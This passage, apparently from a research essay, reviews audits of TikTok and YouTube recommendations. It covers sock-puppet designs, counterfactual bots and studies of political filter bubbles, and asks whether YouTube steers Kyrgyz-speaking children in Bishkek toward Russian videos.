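The researchers measured whether promotion followed the user's interest, using promotional videos other than formal adverts. Beauty was the subject of 136 of the 148 videos (92%) shown to the girl interested in beauty, and 5 of the 89 (6%) shown to minors with other interests. The researchers call this difference of 86 percentage points the profiling effect.

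| Interest | Formal adverts: minor | Formal adverts: adult | Profiling effect in other promotion: minor | Profiling effect in other promotion: adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 21 | 6 | 86 points | 60 points |
| Fitness | 0 | 301 | 84 points | 67 points |
| Gaming | 7 | 208 | 93 points | 87 points |

TikTok seems to treat minors differently when showing formal adverts. EU law bans adverts based on profiling minors, and the young fitness and gaming accounts saw almost no formal adverts. The young beauty account saw more than the matching adult account, but only one of its 21 formal adverts was about beauty. Other promotional videos matched minors' interests very closely, and creators had labelled only 14 of the 237 that the minors saw.

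The researchers conclude that this targeting of minors was five to eight times as strong as the formal advertising aimed at adults, but that compares different kinds of promotion. Other promotion also followed adults' interests closely, though the effect was 6 to 26 points larger for minors, depending on the interest. Those smaller gaps are uncertain because the study had one pair per interest and no identical accounts to measure chance.

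A high profiling effect also doesn't mean that TikTok singles out promotional videos. Each account had spent ten days liking and saving videos on one subject, so its feed filled with that subject. An influencer's unlabelled beauty promotion would also match an interest in beauty, because it is a beauty video. The team doesn't report how often ordinary videos matched the user's interest, so it isn't clear whether promotional videos matched it more closely.

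Tracking Exposed found a similar division on YouTube in 2022, where the adverts beside children's videos were not personalised but the recommended videos were. A simulated girl who watched Barbie videos was recommended more of them, often with adverts for Barbie products alongside.

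## Separating the platform's steering from the viewer's choice

Suppose a five-year-old in Bishkek watches 20 videos in a week, and five of them are in Kyrgyz. Several different causes could produce this same watch history. YouTube may have offered few Kyrgyz videos, or the child may have skipped the ones it did offer. There may be few Kyrgyz cartoons about the things the child likes. Or other families who watch the same cartoons may also watch Russian ones, so the recommender suggests Russian videos to everyone in the group.

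A simple model shows why nobody can work backwards from the history. Let p be the share of offered videos that are in Kyrgyz, and let k be how many times as likely the child is to pick a given Kyrgyz video as any other. Then:

share watched in Kyrgyz = kp ÷ (kp + 1 − p)

A child who strongly prefers Kyrgyz videos (k = 3) but gets only 10% Kyrgyz offers will watch 25% Kyrgyz. So will a child with no preference (k = 1) who gets 25%, and a child who avoids Kyrgyz (k = 1/3) and gets 50%. A parent could fairly blame YouTube for the low share in the first case but hardly in the last. Over time, the child's preference and YouTube's offers also affect each other, because what the child picks today changes what YouTube offers tomorrow.

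Counting clicks on recommendations doesn't separate the platform's steering from the viewer's choice. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that over 70% of what people watch on YouTube comes from recommendations, but people would have found some of those videos anyway. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. Without the recommendation, the shopper might have searched for a hat and landed on the same page. Similarly, a child who taps on a recommended *Masha and the Bear* episode might otherwise have asked for it by name.

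### What each design holds fixed

For Kyrgyz, the earlier definition of steering becomes:

steering = share of Kyrgyz with the recommender − share of Kyrgyz under the stated alternative

A negative number means steering away from Kyrgyz. Auditors have four main ways to produce the second share, and each keeps different things constant.

| Design | The same in both arms | What differs | What the gap measures |
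|---|---|---|---|
| Follow against ignore | the seed videos | whether the sock puppet plays what YouTube recommends | the effect of going along with recommendations |
| Mirrored seeds | the number of seeds and the browsing rule | the language of the seeds | how strongly YouTube responds to a language |
| Unseeded baseline | the place, time and browsing rule | whether there is a history at all | what the history adds to YouTube's default |
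| Counterfactual bots | a real person's history | whether the bot then copies the person or follows a rule | how blindly following YouTube differs from what the person did |

The Tech Transparency Project's gun-video study compared accounts that followed YouTube's recommendations with accounts that ignored them. Choosing recommended videos at random would have kept the researchers' preferences from influencing the result, but it would not have reflected how children choose videos.

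An unseeded baseline is the easiest design to run on a large scale. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) used it to study YouTube's French "National News" section during the 2022 presidential campaign. Its bots ran more than 12,000 independent sessions, each in a browser without cookies, and collected about 20 sidebar recommendations at each of several steps. This shows what YouTube promotes before it has any data on the viewer, but a child using a tablet rarely goes long without building up a viewing history.

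*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) uses AI agents as sock puppets and separates a user's attributes from the user's behaviour. For example, an auditor could change an account's stated age while keeping its viewing habits the same. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) had regular TikTok users browse their own feeds for two ten-minute sessions. In one session, a browser extension hid a small, randomly chosen fraction of the recommended videos. Because the selection is random, a difference in how people watch can't come from their tastes. A version for families might hide a random half of the Russian cartoons and record whether the child picks a Kyrgyz one or asks for the missing show.

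### Four arms and several answers

A hypothetical audit in Bishkek, in which all the figures are invented, uses four kinds of sock puppet, each run 45 times. The Kyrgyz-seeded and Russian-seeded ones first watch ten cartoons in their respective languages. The unseeded ones watch one wordless video so that YouTube will show them a homepage. "Following" means playing eight videos picked at random from those on offer, which the unseeded ones also do. "Ignoring" means reloading the homepage eight times and playing nothing. Every sock puppet then records its homepage.

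| Arm | Kyrgyz | Russian | English, wordless or other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyrgyz-seeded, following | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Kyrgyz-seeded, ignoring | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| Russian-seeded, following | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Unseeded | 35% | 35% | 30% |

Whether YouTube steers a child who likes Kyrgyz cartoons away from Kyrgyz depends on the comparison. The child gets 15 points less Kyrgyz than if they ignored the recommendations, and 5 points less than the unseeded arm. But the child gets 20 points more than the Russian-seeded arm, which shows that YouTube does respond to the cartoons.

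Most of the content that replaced Kyrgyz was in neither Kyrgyz nor Russian. The Kyrgyz-seeded puppet that followed recommendations got 5 percentage points more Russian than the one that ignored them, but 10 points less than the unseeded puppet that followed them.

Comparing the three arms gives the best evidence of a tilt in this table. Relative to the unseeded arm, ten Russian cartoons raised the Russian share by 35 points, while ten Kyrgyz cartoons lowered the Kyrgyz share by 5 points. The seeding signaled equally strong preferences in both cases, but the recommendations responded very differently.

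Noise would make some of these answers uncertain. If the Kyrgyz share varied between identical trials with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on a difference between two arms of 45 trials would be about 8 points, so the 5-point gap would be indistinguishable from zero. Cutting the margin to 5 points would take about 123 trials per arm.

None of the four arms includes real children. If real children who had watched those ten Kyrgyz cartoons then chose Kyrgyz videos only 20% of the time, a child who accepted whatever YouTube offered would watch more Kyrgyz than they did.

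### Bots that copy real people

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, added that missing comparison for political videos. They argue that ordinary audits can't show what the recommender causes. Even if recommendations lead a sock puppet to partisan videos, the same viewer might have watched equally partisan ones without them. Records of real viewing also fall short, because they show what people clicked but not what YouTube offered.

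The researchers started with Nielsen's record of web browsing by 87,988 Americans on desktop computers from October 2021 to December 2022. They selected 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each, including many from heavy viewers of far-right videos, who are rare. For each history, four bots logged in to separate Google accounts and watched the first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. Then one bot watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed recommendations. One always played the top video in the sidebar, one chose at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one chose at random from the top 15 on the homepage. With repeats, this gave 1,304 runs.

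The bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were, on average, less partisan than those watched by the bots that copied the person. The researchers subtract the recommendation-following bot's average partisan score from the copying bot's and call the result the user's preference. This gap was small for centrists. In their regression, the baseline gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for a random sidebar video and 0.047 for a random homepage video, on a scale where one standard deviation is 0.08. Each far-right video in the first 60 added 0.002 to 0.003. The gap did not grow or shrink as the bots watched more videos, so the recommendations did not draw them step by step toward either extreme.

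That gap can't be attributed to preference alone, because the copied person was using YouTube with its recommendations switched on, as well as arriving through searches, subscriptions and links from other sites. If recommendations had been pulling that person toward partisan videos for years, the method would count the result as the person's own taste. The experiment is good evidence against the claim that people who let YouTube choose end up with more extreme videos than people who choose for themselves, but it can't show what the same people would have watched had YouTube never recommended anything.

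The study also has narrower limits. The bots played each video for half as long as the real person had, and squeezed months of viewing into two or three days. The data exclude phones, where viewing may differ. The researchers scored whole channels rather than single videos, and about 20% of the videos had no score. In test runs, recommendations to logged-out browsers and logged-in accounts differed in how closely they matched the watch history. Chandio and colleagues found no significant difference between the two in popularity or variety, but the Kyrgyz audit relied on similarity to the history and used logged-out sock puppets.

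A bot that always plays the next video is a realistic stand-in for a toddler, because autoplay does the same thing. The arm that copies a real child is harder to run, since researchers would need the viewing history of a family willing to share it. With that history, they could test whether a Kyrgyz-speaking child hears less Kyrgyz with autoplay on than when choosing freely.

### One hundred thousand followers

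Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues' 2023 paper is the published version of the large political audit that seeded each sock puppet with 100 videos of one leaning. The sock puppets fell into five groups, from very left to very right, and always accepted the "Up next" video, so the audit measures what YouTube would serve to a viewer who always accepts its next suggestion.

Its homepage results support opposite conclusions depending on the comparison. The first recommendation on the homepage was a very-right video for 65.5% of the very-right sock puppets and 24.1% of the centrist ones. Measured against the centrist puppets, YouTube steered the very-right ones 41 percentage points toward very-right videos. But the very-right puppets had watched only very-right videos, so measured against their own history, YouTube moved them 34.5 points away. The second comparison fits what Hosseinmardi and colleagues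 found with real viewing histories. People who believe that YouTube traps viewers in filter bubbles tend to use the first.

The videos hardly became more extreme over 20 steps of recommendations. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average slant of the matching videos moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very-left group and from 0.77 to 0.79 for the very-right group.

In the paper, 36.1% of the sock puppets received at least one recommendation from a channel that researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic. Such channels never supplied more than 2.5% of recommendations at any step, and across all five groups they supplied about 90,000 of 8 million, or 1.1%. Each sock puppet received around 80 recommendations, so even a rate that low reaches many viewers. If the 90,000 had been spread at random, about 59% of sock puppets would have received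 one, so they were concentrated in fewer trails. For a parent, the share of children who ever see a disturbing video may matter more than the share of videos that are disturbing, and auditors of children's recommendations could easily report both.

A smaller test in the same paper would transfer well to Kyrgyzstan. The researchers gave just over thirty sock puppets a balanced history of 40% very-left, 20% centrist and 40% very-right videos, and their recommendations still leaned heavily to the right. An audit of children could seed a sock puppet with five Kyrgyz cartoons and five Russian ones, then measure which language is recommended more. This history would be closer to the viewing habits of many Bishkek families than ten cartoons in one language. Because it would contain the same number of videos in each language, that number could not explain any lean in the recommendations.

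Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on what real users click. They also point out that YouTube partly connects people who already want extreme videos with publishers who are paid to make them, and that the algorithm is therefore only part of the cause.

### How quickly a viewer can change course

If a viewer can easily change what YouTube recommends, the viewer's choices are more responsible for later recommendations. In March 2021, researchers in Slovakia tested this with conspiracy theories for *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*. Their sock puppets, whose accounts gave an age of about 30, watched 40 videos promoting a conspiracy theory and then 40 debunking it. The researchers ran this ten times for each of five topics.

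The researchers scored each recommended video 1 if it promoted a conspiracy theory, −1 if it debunked one and 0 otherwise, then averaged the scores of the top ten recommendations beside a video. For 9/11 conspiracy theories, the average rose from 0.10 to 0.42 after the accounts watched promoting videos, then fell to 0.07 after they watched debunking ones. The share of recommendations that promoted conspiracy theories rose from 14% to 43%, then fell to 13%. Recommendations on vaccine conspiracies worsened in a similar way but by less, then improved. For chemtrails, the flat earth and the moon landings, watching promoting videos had no significant effect, so there was no clear filter bubble for the debunking videos to undo. Search results did not get significantly worse on any topic.

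Srba, Moro and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles*, extended the analysis by training a classifier to label the videos that people hadn't. The classifier was 82% accurate and let them follow the recommendations after every video instead of at a few points. On most topics, the number of debunking recommendations jumped after the first debunking video, both on the homepage and beside the video. The researchers conclude that recommendations depend strongly on what the viewer has just watched.

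That finding could also help explain why the Kyrgyz-child sock puppets started with mostly Kyrgyz recommendations and lost them within eight random steps. If the latest video strongly influences recommendations, a single Kyrgyz cartoon can quickly bring back Kyrgyz videos, but so can a single English song remove them. A parent who plays a Kyrgyz cartoon before handing over the tablet may get Kyrgyz recommendations for a few minutes.

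Recommendations based on old interests disappear from the sidebar faster than from the homepage. In a second experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had bots watch 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switch to a moderate viewer's. Far-right videos had nearly disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 moderate videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. When the bots had watched 120 far-right videos first, the homepage took longer to change, but the sidebar took no longer than before. A family trying to change its homepage can therefore expect it to take weeks of ordinary viewing.

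### "Not interested" and other buttons

YouTube's buttons are a faster way to object. Liu and colleagues tested how well the buttons work, using 139 sock puppets logged in to adult accounts. Each sock puppet watched 40 videos on one of four political or religious topics, then applied one method 40 times to try to get rid of the topic. The table gives the average change in the topic's share of the homepage.

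| Method | Change |
|---|---|
| Click "Not interested" | −88% |
| Delete videos from the watch history | −77% |
| Click "Don't recommend channel" | −49% |
| Dislike videos already watched | −45% |
| Watch neutral news | −38% |
| Dislike recommended videos | −30% |
| Only refresh the page | +32% |

Each combination of topic and method had only five sock puppets and 50 recommendations, so a repeat could easily change the order of the middle of the table. The top result is more secure, because "Not interested" significantly reduced recommendations on all four topics. No method significantly changed the recommendations beside a video.

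Using "Don't recommend channel" almost eliminated the blocked channels, but other channels on the same topic kept appearing. Similarly, when a Bishkek family blocked popular Russian bloggers, YouTube replaced them with English content rather than Kyrgyz.

Liu and colleagues describe a field experiment in which real users with a browser extension got a different ranking. "Don't recommend channel" produced the recommendations least like the unwanted ones. Those users could object to videos on any topic and keep watching whatever they liked, so both results may be right.

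People also have to find the feedback buttons. In a survey of American adults by Liu and colleagues, 44% didn't know that "Not interested" existed. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), which ran controlled experiments with accounts on TikTok's mobile app, found that the same button was the most effective explicit signal there but was hard to find in the interface.

All these YouTube experiments used adult histories, adult accounts or political topics, and none tested a language. A four-year-old can't read "Not interested". The button also requires a login on YouTube, and many children watch without one. Even a parent would have to reject Russian cartoons one at a time, and YouTube might treat this as a dislike of cartoons in general. An auditor could still easily test the button by having a sock puppet click "Not interested" on 40 Russian cartoons and checking whether Kyrgyz cartoons, English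 cartoons or something else replaced them.

### Supply, popularity and families who watch in two languages

YouTube's recommendations could favor one language without any rule about language, because of the number of videos in each language, their popularity or the habits of families who watch in two languages.

YouTube doesn't publish how many of its videos are in each language. McGrady and colleagues estimate from a random sample that, at the end of 2022, about 20.1% of videos were in English, 7.6% in Hindi, 6.2% in Spanish and 4.2% in Russian. Few people ever see most of the videos in that sample. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023) put the total at more than 13 billion public videos. English videos outnumber Russian ones nearly five to one in that catalogue, so it is a poor guide to what YouTube recommends in Bishkek.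 The relevant supply must be narrower, perhaps children's videos that people in the region watch, and nobody has published the Kyrgyz share of those.

A language's share of views can differ greatly from its share of videos. Pew Research Center (2019) studied a week of uploads from channels with at least 250,000 subscribers. Fewer than one in five of the videos were in English, but the English ones got more views than the others. If there were 100 Kyrgyz cartoons with 10,000 views each and 1,000 Russian ones with 200,000 each, the Kyrgyz cartoons would be 9% of the videos but only 0.5% of the views. There is some evidence that popularity doesn't fully explain recommendations, since Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that following them didn't consistently lead to more popular or less popular videos than real people chose. But those people were choosing from a large English catalogue.

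Dubbing makes the supply harder to count. According to YouTube, the science presenter Mark Rober's videos have dubbed audio in over 30 languages on average. Anyone measuring catalogue share has to decide whether to count such a video once or once per language.

The habits of bilingual families are probably the least obvious cause of Russian recommendations. Suppose 1,000 children watch a certain Kyrgyz cartoon. 700 of them come from bilingual families and choose Russian for eight of their next ten videos. The other 300 choose only Kyrgyz. Of the 10,000 videos they watch next, 5,600 (56%) are Russian. A recommender that suggests what viewers of this cartoon usually watch next would mostly suggest Russian, even to the 300 children who never choose it.

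This effect gives Kyrgyz viewers many Russian suggestions but Russian viewers practically no Kyrgyz ones. Suppose a Russian cartoon has a million viewers, including the same 700 bilingual children, and nobody else among them watches Kyrgyz. Of the ten million videos these viewers watch next, 1,400 are in Kyrgyz, or about one in 7,000. A large difference in audience size between the two languages is enough to produce the pattern in the four-arm example, where Russian seeds worked and Kyrgyz seeds didn't.

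A recommender that used the child's whole history should soon tell the two groups apart, since in the example a bilingual child would choose ten Kyrgyz videos in a row only about once in ten million times. If this explanation is right, the sidebar's recommendations should drift further toward the majority language than the homepage's, because the sidebar draws less on that history. Anyone with the Kyrgyz audit's data could test this. To isolate popularity, an auditor could find Kyrgyz and Russian cartoons with similar view counts and check whether YouTube still recommends the Russian ones more often.

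### Does a skew without a rule count as steering?

Someone who argues that YouTube steers children away from Kyrgyz can point out that steering, as defined here, doesn't require intention. YouTube decides how much weight to give to the habits of similar viewers, to popularity and to the browser's language setting. If it gave the language setting more weight, it would recommend more Kyrgyz to a child whose browser is set to Kyrgyz, so the current version steers the child away by comparison. Relying on similar viewers also predictably disadvantages small groups, because larger groups supply most of the data.

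Someone could argue that without the recommender, the child would still find a catalogue with many more popular Russian cartoons than Kyrgyz ones, and friends who talk about them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues make a similar argument about politics, where they want critics to pay more attention to the supply of and demand for problematic videos. On this view, the remedy is to make Kyrgyz videos that more children want. Dubbing could help especially, because a Kyrgyz audio track on a popular cartoon would share the cartoon's existing views and audience. YouTube reports that extra audio tracks tripled views on the chef Jamie Oliver's channel, though the Kyrgyz market is much smaller than those most creators would dub for first.

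The second argument is stronger for the 700 bilingual children than for the 300 who watch only Kyrgyz. When YouTube recommends Russian cartoons to the bilingual children, it predicts their choices fairly well, and they would probably watch much the same things without recommendations. The same recommendations are a mistake for the other 300, who get less Kyrgyz than they would choose and have to search for the rest. The recommender steers these children, even if it only treated them like their neighbours. The Kyrgyz-child sock puppets resemble the 300 because they had watched only Kyrgyz cartoons before they started to browse.

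## What records of real viewers show

A sock puppet seeded with ten Kyrgyz cartoons imitates a child who chooses only videos in Kyrgyz. To find out how many real children do this, researchers need records of what children watch and, ideally, of what YouTube offers them.

### How researchers get the records

In data donation, people give researchers a record of their own viewing, often the history that the platform already keeps. A donated history can go back years and include viewing on phones and televisions, but it lists only the videos the person played, not the ones YouTube recommended. Members of a browser-extension panel install a program that logs the recommendations on each page as well as the videos they play. The program works only in a computer's browser and records only from the day of installation.

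Many teenagers are willing to donate their social media data to researchers. Yap, Skeggs and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Data Donation With Adolescents*, ran a two-week trial with 358 people aged 13 to 18. The trial did not cover YouTube, but 78.9% of participants donated Instagram data and 65.8% donated TikTok data. They had volunteered for a demanding study, so an ordinary class of teenagers would probably donate less.

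Parents have to donate toddlers' viewing records. Woods, McClure and colleagues (2026), in *YouTube Viewing and Content Quality in Toddlers*, asked parents of two-year-olds in an American Midwestern state for links to the last ten videos their child had watched. Parents gave no links for 42 of the 200 children who regularly watched the main site. Some of these children watched without an account or with the history switched off, and some parents didn't have the right device with them or declined. The researchers also got no links for children who used only YouTube Kids, because that app did not offer a history until February 2025. Donation therefore misses many children who watch without logging in, which is the kind of viewing the Kyrgyz audit simulated.

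### What young children watched

Woods and colleagues ended up with 1,032 different videos from 158 children. About 74% carried YouTube's "Made for Kids" label. Violence was so rare that the researchers dropped it as a separate category, and only about 6% of the videos they could judge showed seriously bad behaviour, such as violence or constant mocking. High-quality educational videos were also uncommon, at about 17%.

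The results of an earlier study look worse. Mostafavi's *Young Kids' YouTube Viewing Dominated by Consumerism, Ads* describes a report on more than 1,600 videos that 183 families supplied in spring 2020. The children were eight or younger, and 27% of the videos they watched were meant for older audiences. Three in ten videos contained at least mild physical violence, including footage of games such as Fortnite, and about 6% had mild or moderate sexual content. The two studies differ in the children's ages and in what the coders counted, so comparing them can't show that YouTube improved in between.

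Both give a better idea of ordinary viewing than an audit that starts from a search for extreme diets, but neither can separate YouTube's influence from the family's. A seven-year-old who watches Fortnite videos may have tapped on a recommendation or asked an older sister to find them.

The toddler study recruited only families who mainly spoke English at home, yet 97 of the 1,032 videos (9%) were in another language. Some toddlers will watch a song whether or not they understand it, so a few foreign-language videos in a child's history are weak evidence of steering by YouTube's recommendations.

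### A panel in Ukraine and Poland

The panel most relevant to language consisted of adults. In 2023, Texty.org.ua, a Ukrainian data-journalism outlet, asked 205 people in Ukraine and 122 in Poland, all recruited by research agencies, to install an application that recorded their YouTube viewing and recommendations. All of them used YouTube in Chrome on their own computers at least several times a week.

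In *The Piggyback Trick*, Kulchynsky, Pastukh and colleagues (2023) found an almost linear relationship in Ukraine between how much people watched in Russian and how many Russian videos YouTube recommended to them. The same held for Ukrainian. One participant, whom the journalists nicknamed "Vatnik" (slang for someone with pro-Russian views), watched 153 videos in Russian and 15 in Ukrainian.

YouTube could favor Russian videos even if the share of Russian recommendations rises in a straight line with the share of Russian videos a person watches. Suppose 20% of everyone's recommendations were always Russian and the rest matched their viewing. Someone who watched half their videos in Russian would get 60% Russian recommendations, someone who watched none would get 20%, and everyone else would fall on the same straight line. Viewers who watch no Russian videos would show this bias most clearly,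 but the Ukrainian sample included none.

The line also doesn't separate cause from effect. People who watch Russian videos get more of them recommended, but people who get them recommended probably watch more too. Sock puppets are better for this question because the researcher chooses their watch history. When Escher and colleagues had theirs watch ten Russian cartoons, the recommendations turned Russian, so at least part of the relationship comes from YouTube responding to what viewers watch.

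### How often people follow a recommendation

Most of the Ukrainian participants watched no more than 15% of the videos YouTube recommended, and some never clicked on a recommendation during the study. That looks low, since the journalists also cite YouTube's chief product officer as saying that recommendations drive 70% of viewing time.

The 15% figure is a weaker measure of YouTube's influence than it seems. One participant, nicknamed "The Regular", got 17 recommendations beside some videos and 48 beside another. Someone who always chose their next video from 17 recommendations would be following YouTube completely, yet would watch only 6% of what it offered. The share of a person's viewing that came from recommendations is more useful. It was one video in five for The Regular, who was among the participants who followed recommendations most.

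The two figures may describe much the same behaviour. *Entertainment and the Anti-Ukrainian Bubble*, Texty's report on Poland, counts about 420,000 recommendations and nearly 300,000 views, or 1.4 recommendations per view. A single page can show dozens of recommendations, so the count must leave many out, perhaps by including each video only once. If the Ukrainian data had the same ratio, watching 15% of the recommendations would account for 21% of all views.

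Texty's one in five is still far below YouTube's 70%. YouTube's figure measures time and presumably includes phones and televisions, where autoplay can run for hours. Texty counted videos that adults watched at a computer, where typing a search is easy. A toddler's viewing on a television is probably closer to YouTube's figure, but that is a guess. In the Bishkek families that Escher's team visited, children typed in searches together, and toddlers who couldn't yet talk helped choose by pointing at thumbnails.

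### Why the Kyrgyz child drifted

The Ukrainian adults' recommendations roughly matched the language they watched. The Kyrgyz-child sock puppets started with mostly Kyrgyz recommendations but lost them within eight steps. The obvious explanations for the difference are that the puppets imitated children, had short histories, or watched in a language with few videos. The audit's other personas make it possible to check each explanation.

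| Viewer | Kind of video watched | History | Language's catalogue | Recommendations matched the language? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian panel | adults' | probably long | medium to large | roughly |
| Kyrgyz-adult sock puppet | adults' | 10 videos | small | yes |
| Russian-child sock puppet | children's | 10 videos | large | yes |
| Kyrgyz-child sock puppet | children's | 10 videos | small | only at first |

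Only the combination of children's videos and a small language led to the drift. The Kyrgyz adult had an equally short history and an equally small language but stayed in Kyrgyz. The Russian child watched cartoons but stayed in Russian.

"Child" here describes the videos, not the viewer, since none of the sock puppets gave YouTube an age. YouTube might treat children's videos differently partly because of a legal settlement. According to *COPPAcalypse?* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2024), YouTube stopped personalising adverts, search and recommendations for child-directed content in January 2020, after an American case over children's privacy. If YouTube largely ignored the ten Kyrgyz cartoons when it built the viewer's profile, it would have to rely on the video playing and on what other people watch next.

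That fits the drift, but personalisation can't have disappeared entirely. Le Merrer and colleagues found that watching three children's videos was enough to change a homepage. The Russian child's recommendations stayed in Russian either because its viewing history influenced them or because a popular Russian cartoon mostly leads to other Russian cartoons. Escher and colleagues could check whether their seed videos carry the label, which Woods and colleagues recognised by a prompt to watch on YouTube Kids and the lack of a comments section.

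The Polish half of the Texty study suggests another reason. Polish viewers were much less exposed to Russian videos than Ukrainian viewers were, which the journalists attribute mainly to the fact that most Poles don't speak Russian. This result was partly built into the sample, because the agency had recruited people who watched in Polish. But it still fits the idea that the recommender links languages through people who watch videos in both, and wordless cartoons can create such links between children who speak different languages.

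History length may have a smaller effect. Eight random videos added to ten seeds make up 44% of a sock puppet's history, but would make up only 0.4% for someone who has watched 2,000 videos. The Regular's recommendations were very hard to shift. After he played a song on a blogger's channel, only one of the 48 recommendations was in YouTube's music category, and the rest were about politics and the war. Liu and colleagues had found that 40 videos on one topic barely changed the sidebar, so a real person's years of viewing may affect it more than a sock puppet's short history can. Recommendations to a Kyrgyz-speaking child with a long Kyrgyz viewing history might therefore drift more slowly than the audit suggests.

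### What children in Bishkek watched

Few children in the Bishkek fieldwork seem to have had a history like that. Before the audit, members of Escher's team spent about eight months with 15 ethnic Kyrgyz families who had moved to the capital within the last two generations. The families had 46 children, aged nine months to 16 years. The researchers joined meals, homework and screen time, and made over 100 hours of recordings.

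Of 74 YouTube videos that the children watched, 70 were in Russian, one was in English, three had only instrumental music, and none were in Kyrgyz.

Seventy-four videos is a small sample. Parents said their children spent at least two to three hours a day on online media. At 12 minutes each, the median length of the American toddlers' videos, one child watching for two hours a day would get through 74 videos in about a week. The videos are also not independent, because the children often watched in groups and the researchers found the families through personal networks. Even if the 74 videos carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, finding none in Kyrgyz would make it unlikely that more than about 14% of such children's viewing is in Kyrgyz.

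A new visitor in Bishkek got as many Kyrgyz videos as Russian ones on the homepage. If 30% of the children's recommendations had been in Kyrgyz and they had picked at random, the chance of no Kyrgyz video in 20 picks would be below 0.1%. Either YouTube was by then recommending very few Kyrgyz videos to the children, or the children were skipping them. The observers can't tell which, because they recorded what the children played but not everything on the screen.

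These children look much more like the audit's Russian-child persona, which got mostly Russian recommendations throughout. A child who has watched ten Kyrgyz cartoons in a row would then be rare, or would have parents who had just decided to change the family's viewing. For the families in the fieldwork, the recommendations that follow such a run probably mattered less than which videos the children started with and which language they searched in.

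### Whether the videos changed how children speak

The fieldwork gives good evidence that children pick up language from YouTube. They sang and quoted "Девочка Уэнсдей" ("Girl Wednesday"), a Russian fan-made video, and used phrases from their favourite bloggers. Their Russian also sounded closer to Moscow speech than their parents', and they didn't mix in Kyrgyz as the adults did. They must have learned this from a source other than their parents, and Russian videos are a likely one, along with school and friends.

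It is much harder to show that YouTube made children prefer Russian to Kyrgyz. Escher and colleagues write that many of the children spoke only Russian, even when addressed in Kyrgyz. Caregivers and teachers named YouTube as one of the main causes. But the study didn't follow comparable families without YouTube or measure the children's Kyrgyz before they began watching. A child who already speaks better Russian will also choose more Russian videos, so the same pattern would appear if the children's language affected what they watched.

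Some middle-class parents in Bishkek speak to their children mostly in Russian, which pushes the children toward that language, as schools and job prospects do. Children also notice which language people respect. People in the city stereotype those who speak only Kyrgyz as backward and rural, and the children in the study said they were ashamed of how they spoke Kyrgyz. Oxus Society's *The Fight for the Right to Speak Kyrgyz in Kyrgyzstan's Capital* describes a Bishkek pizza restaurant where the manager told a young man that company rules forbade him to sing a Kyrgyz karaoke song.

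Neighbours also influence language use. Agadjanian and Nedoluzhko found in a nationally representative survey that people in Kyrgyzstan know and use more Russian in ethnically mixed communities. Bishkek has been ethnically mixed since long before YouTube existed. Soviet schools made Russian compulsory, and advancement depended on it.

A family that values Russian may speak it at home, choose a Russian school and search YouTube in Russian. Its children would watch Russian videos and speak Russian even if the videos had no effect. A sample of 15 families is too small to separate the effect of the videos from that of home and school statistically.

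Evidence from villages could be better because children there hear less Russian outside YouTube. Escher and colleagues report that people in mainly Kyrgyz-speaking regions know children who started speaking Russian after watching YouTube. One government employee said her granddaughter, who lived in a village in Chui, could name colours in English and Russian but not in Kyrgyz. But Chui is the region around Bishkek, so the girl may have learned Russian in other ways. These are relatives' stories, and people who worry about YouTube are more likely to remember and repeat them.

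A comparison with Kyrgyz families abroad suggests that surroundings matter. McDermott and Nurdinova, in *The 8th Oblast?*, quote a joke that people speak more Kyrgyz in Chicago than in Bishkek. If that is even partly true, children can keep the language in a city where they have the same access to YouTube. But the joke reflects how people see the two cities, and families who emigrate may differ from those who stay.

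Experiments with real viewers can test the effect of recommendations directly, because the researchers decide who sees what. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* tested this for political opinions, using real YouTube recommendations that the researchers had filtered by topic and stance. The small effects reported in its title are a reason not to assume that whatever YouTube offers will change the viewer. They provide little evidence about a four-year-old who hears Russian for two hours a day over several years, at the age when children learn to talk.

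### Complaints about other languages

*How to Curb Disinformation in Your YouTube Feed*, a later article about the Texty panel, describes a similar complaint in Ukraine, where the public is deeply concerned about the dominance of Russian on YouTube. It argues that when people gave up Russian videos after the full-scale invasion in February 2022, YouTube kept recommending videos that matched their old interests.

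The panel's participants installed the application in summer 2023, about a year and a half after the invasion, so the journalists couldn't watch anyone's recommendations adjust to a switch in language. Kulchynsky and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how fast YouTube adapts when a viewer switches. The complaint is still plausible, since Hosseinmardi and colleagues' bots still got a few far-right videos on the homepage after watching 90 moderate ones. The article's proposed remedy is for YouTube to give weight to the Ukrainian language in recommendations to people in Ukraine. That would help someone who is trying to switch, but it would also override the history of someone who prefers Russian.

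For smaller languages there are more complaints and fewer measurements. Escher and colleagues cite Indigenous communities who fear that platforms lead their children to prefer English, and write that only anecdotes supported such fears before their audit. The evidence for optimism is equally thin. Optimists point to projects such as a Twitter account that posts a Chickasaw word every day, which shows that someone is publishing in the language but not that any children are reading it.

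## Whether audits agree with each other and last

Two large audits of YouTube's political recommendations reached opposite conclusions. In 2022, Haroon and colleagues found that sock puppets with a balanced history got recommendations that leaned right. In 2023, Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that the recommender leans left in the United States. The teams handled accounts differently, played different amounts of each video and started from different videos, which may explain the disagreement.

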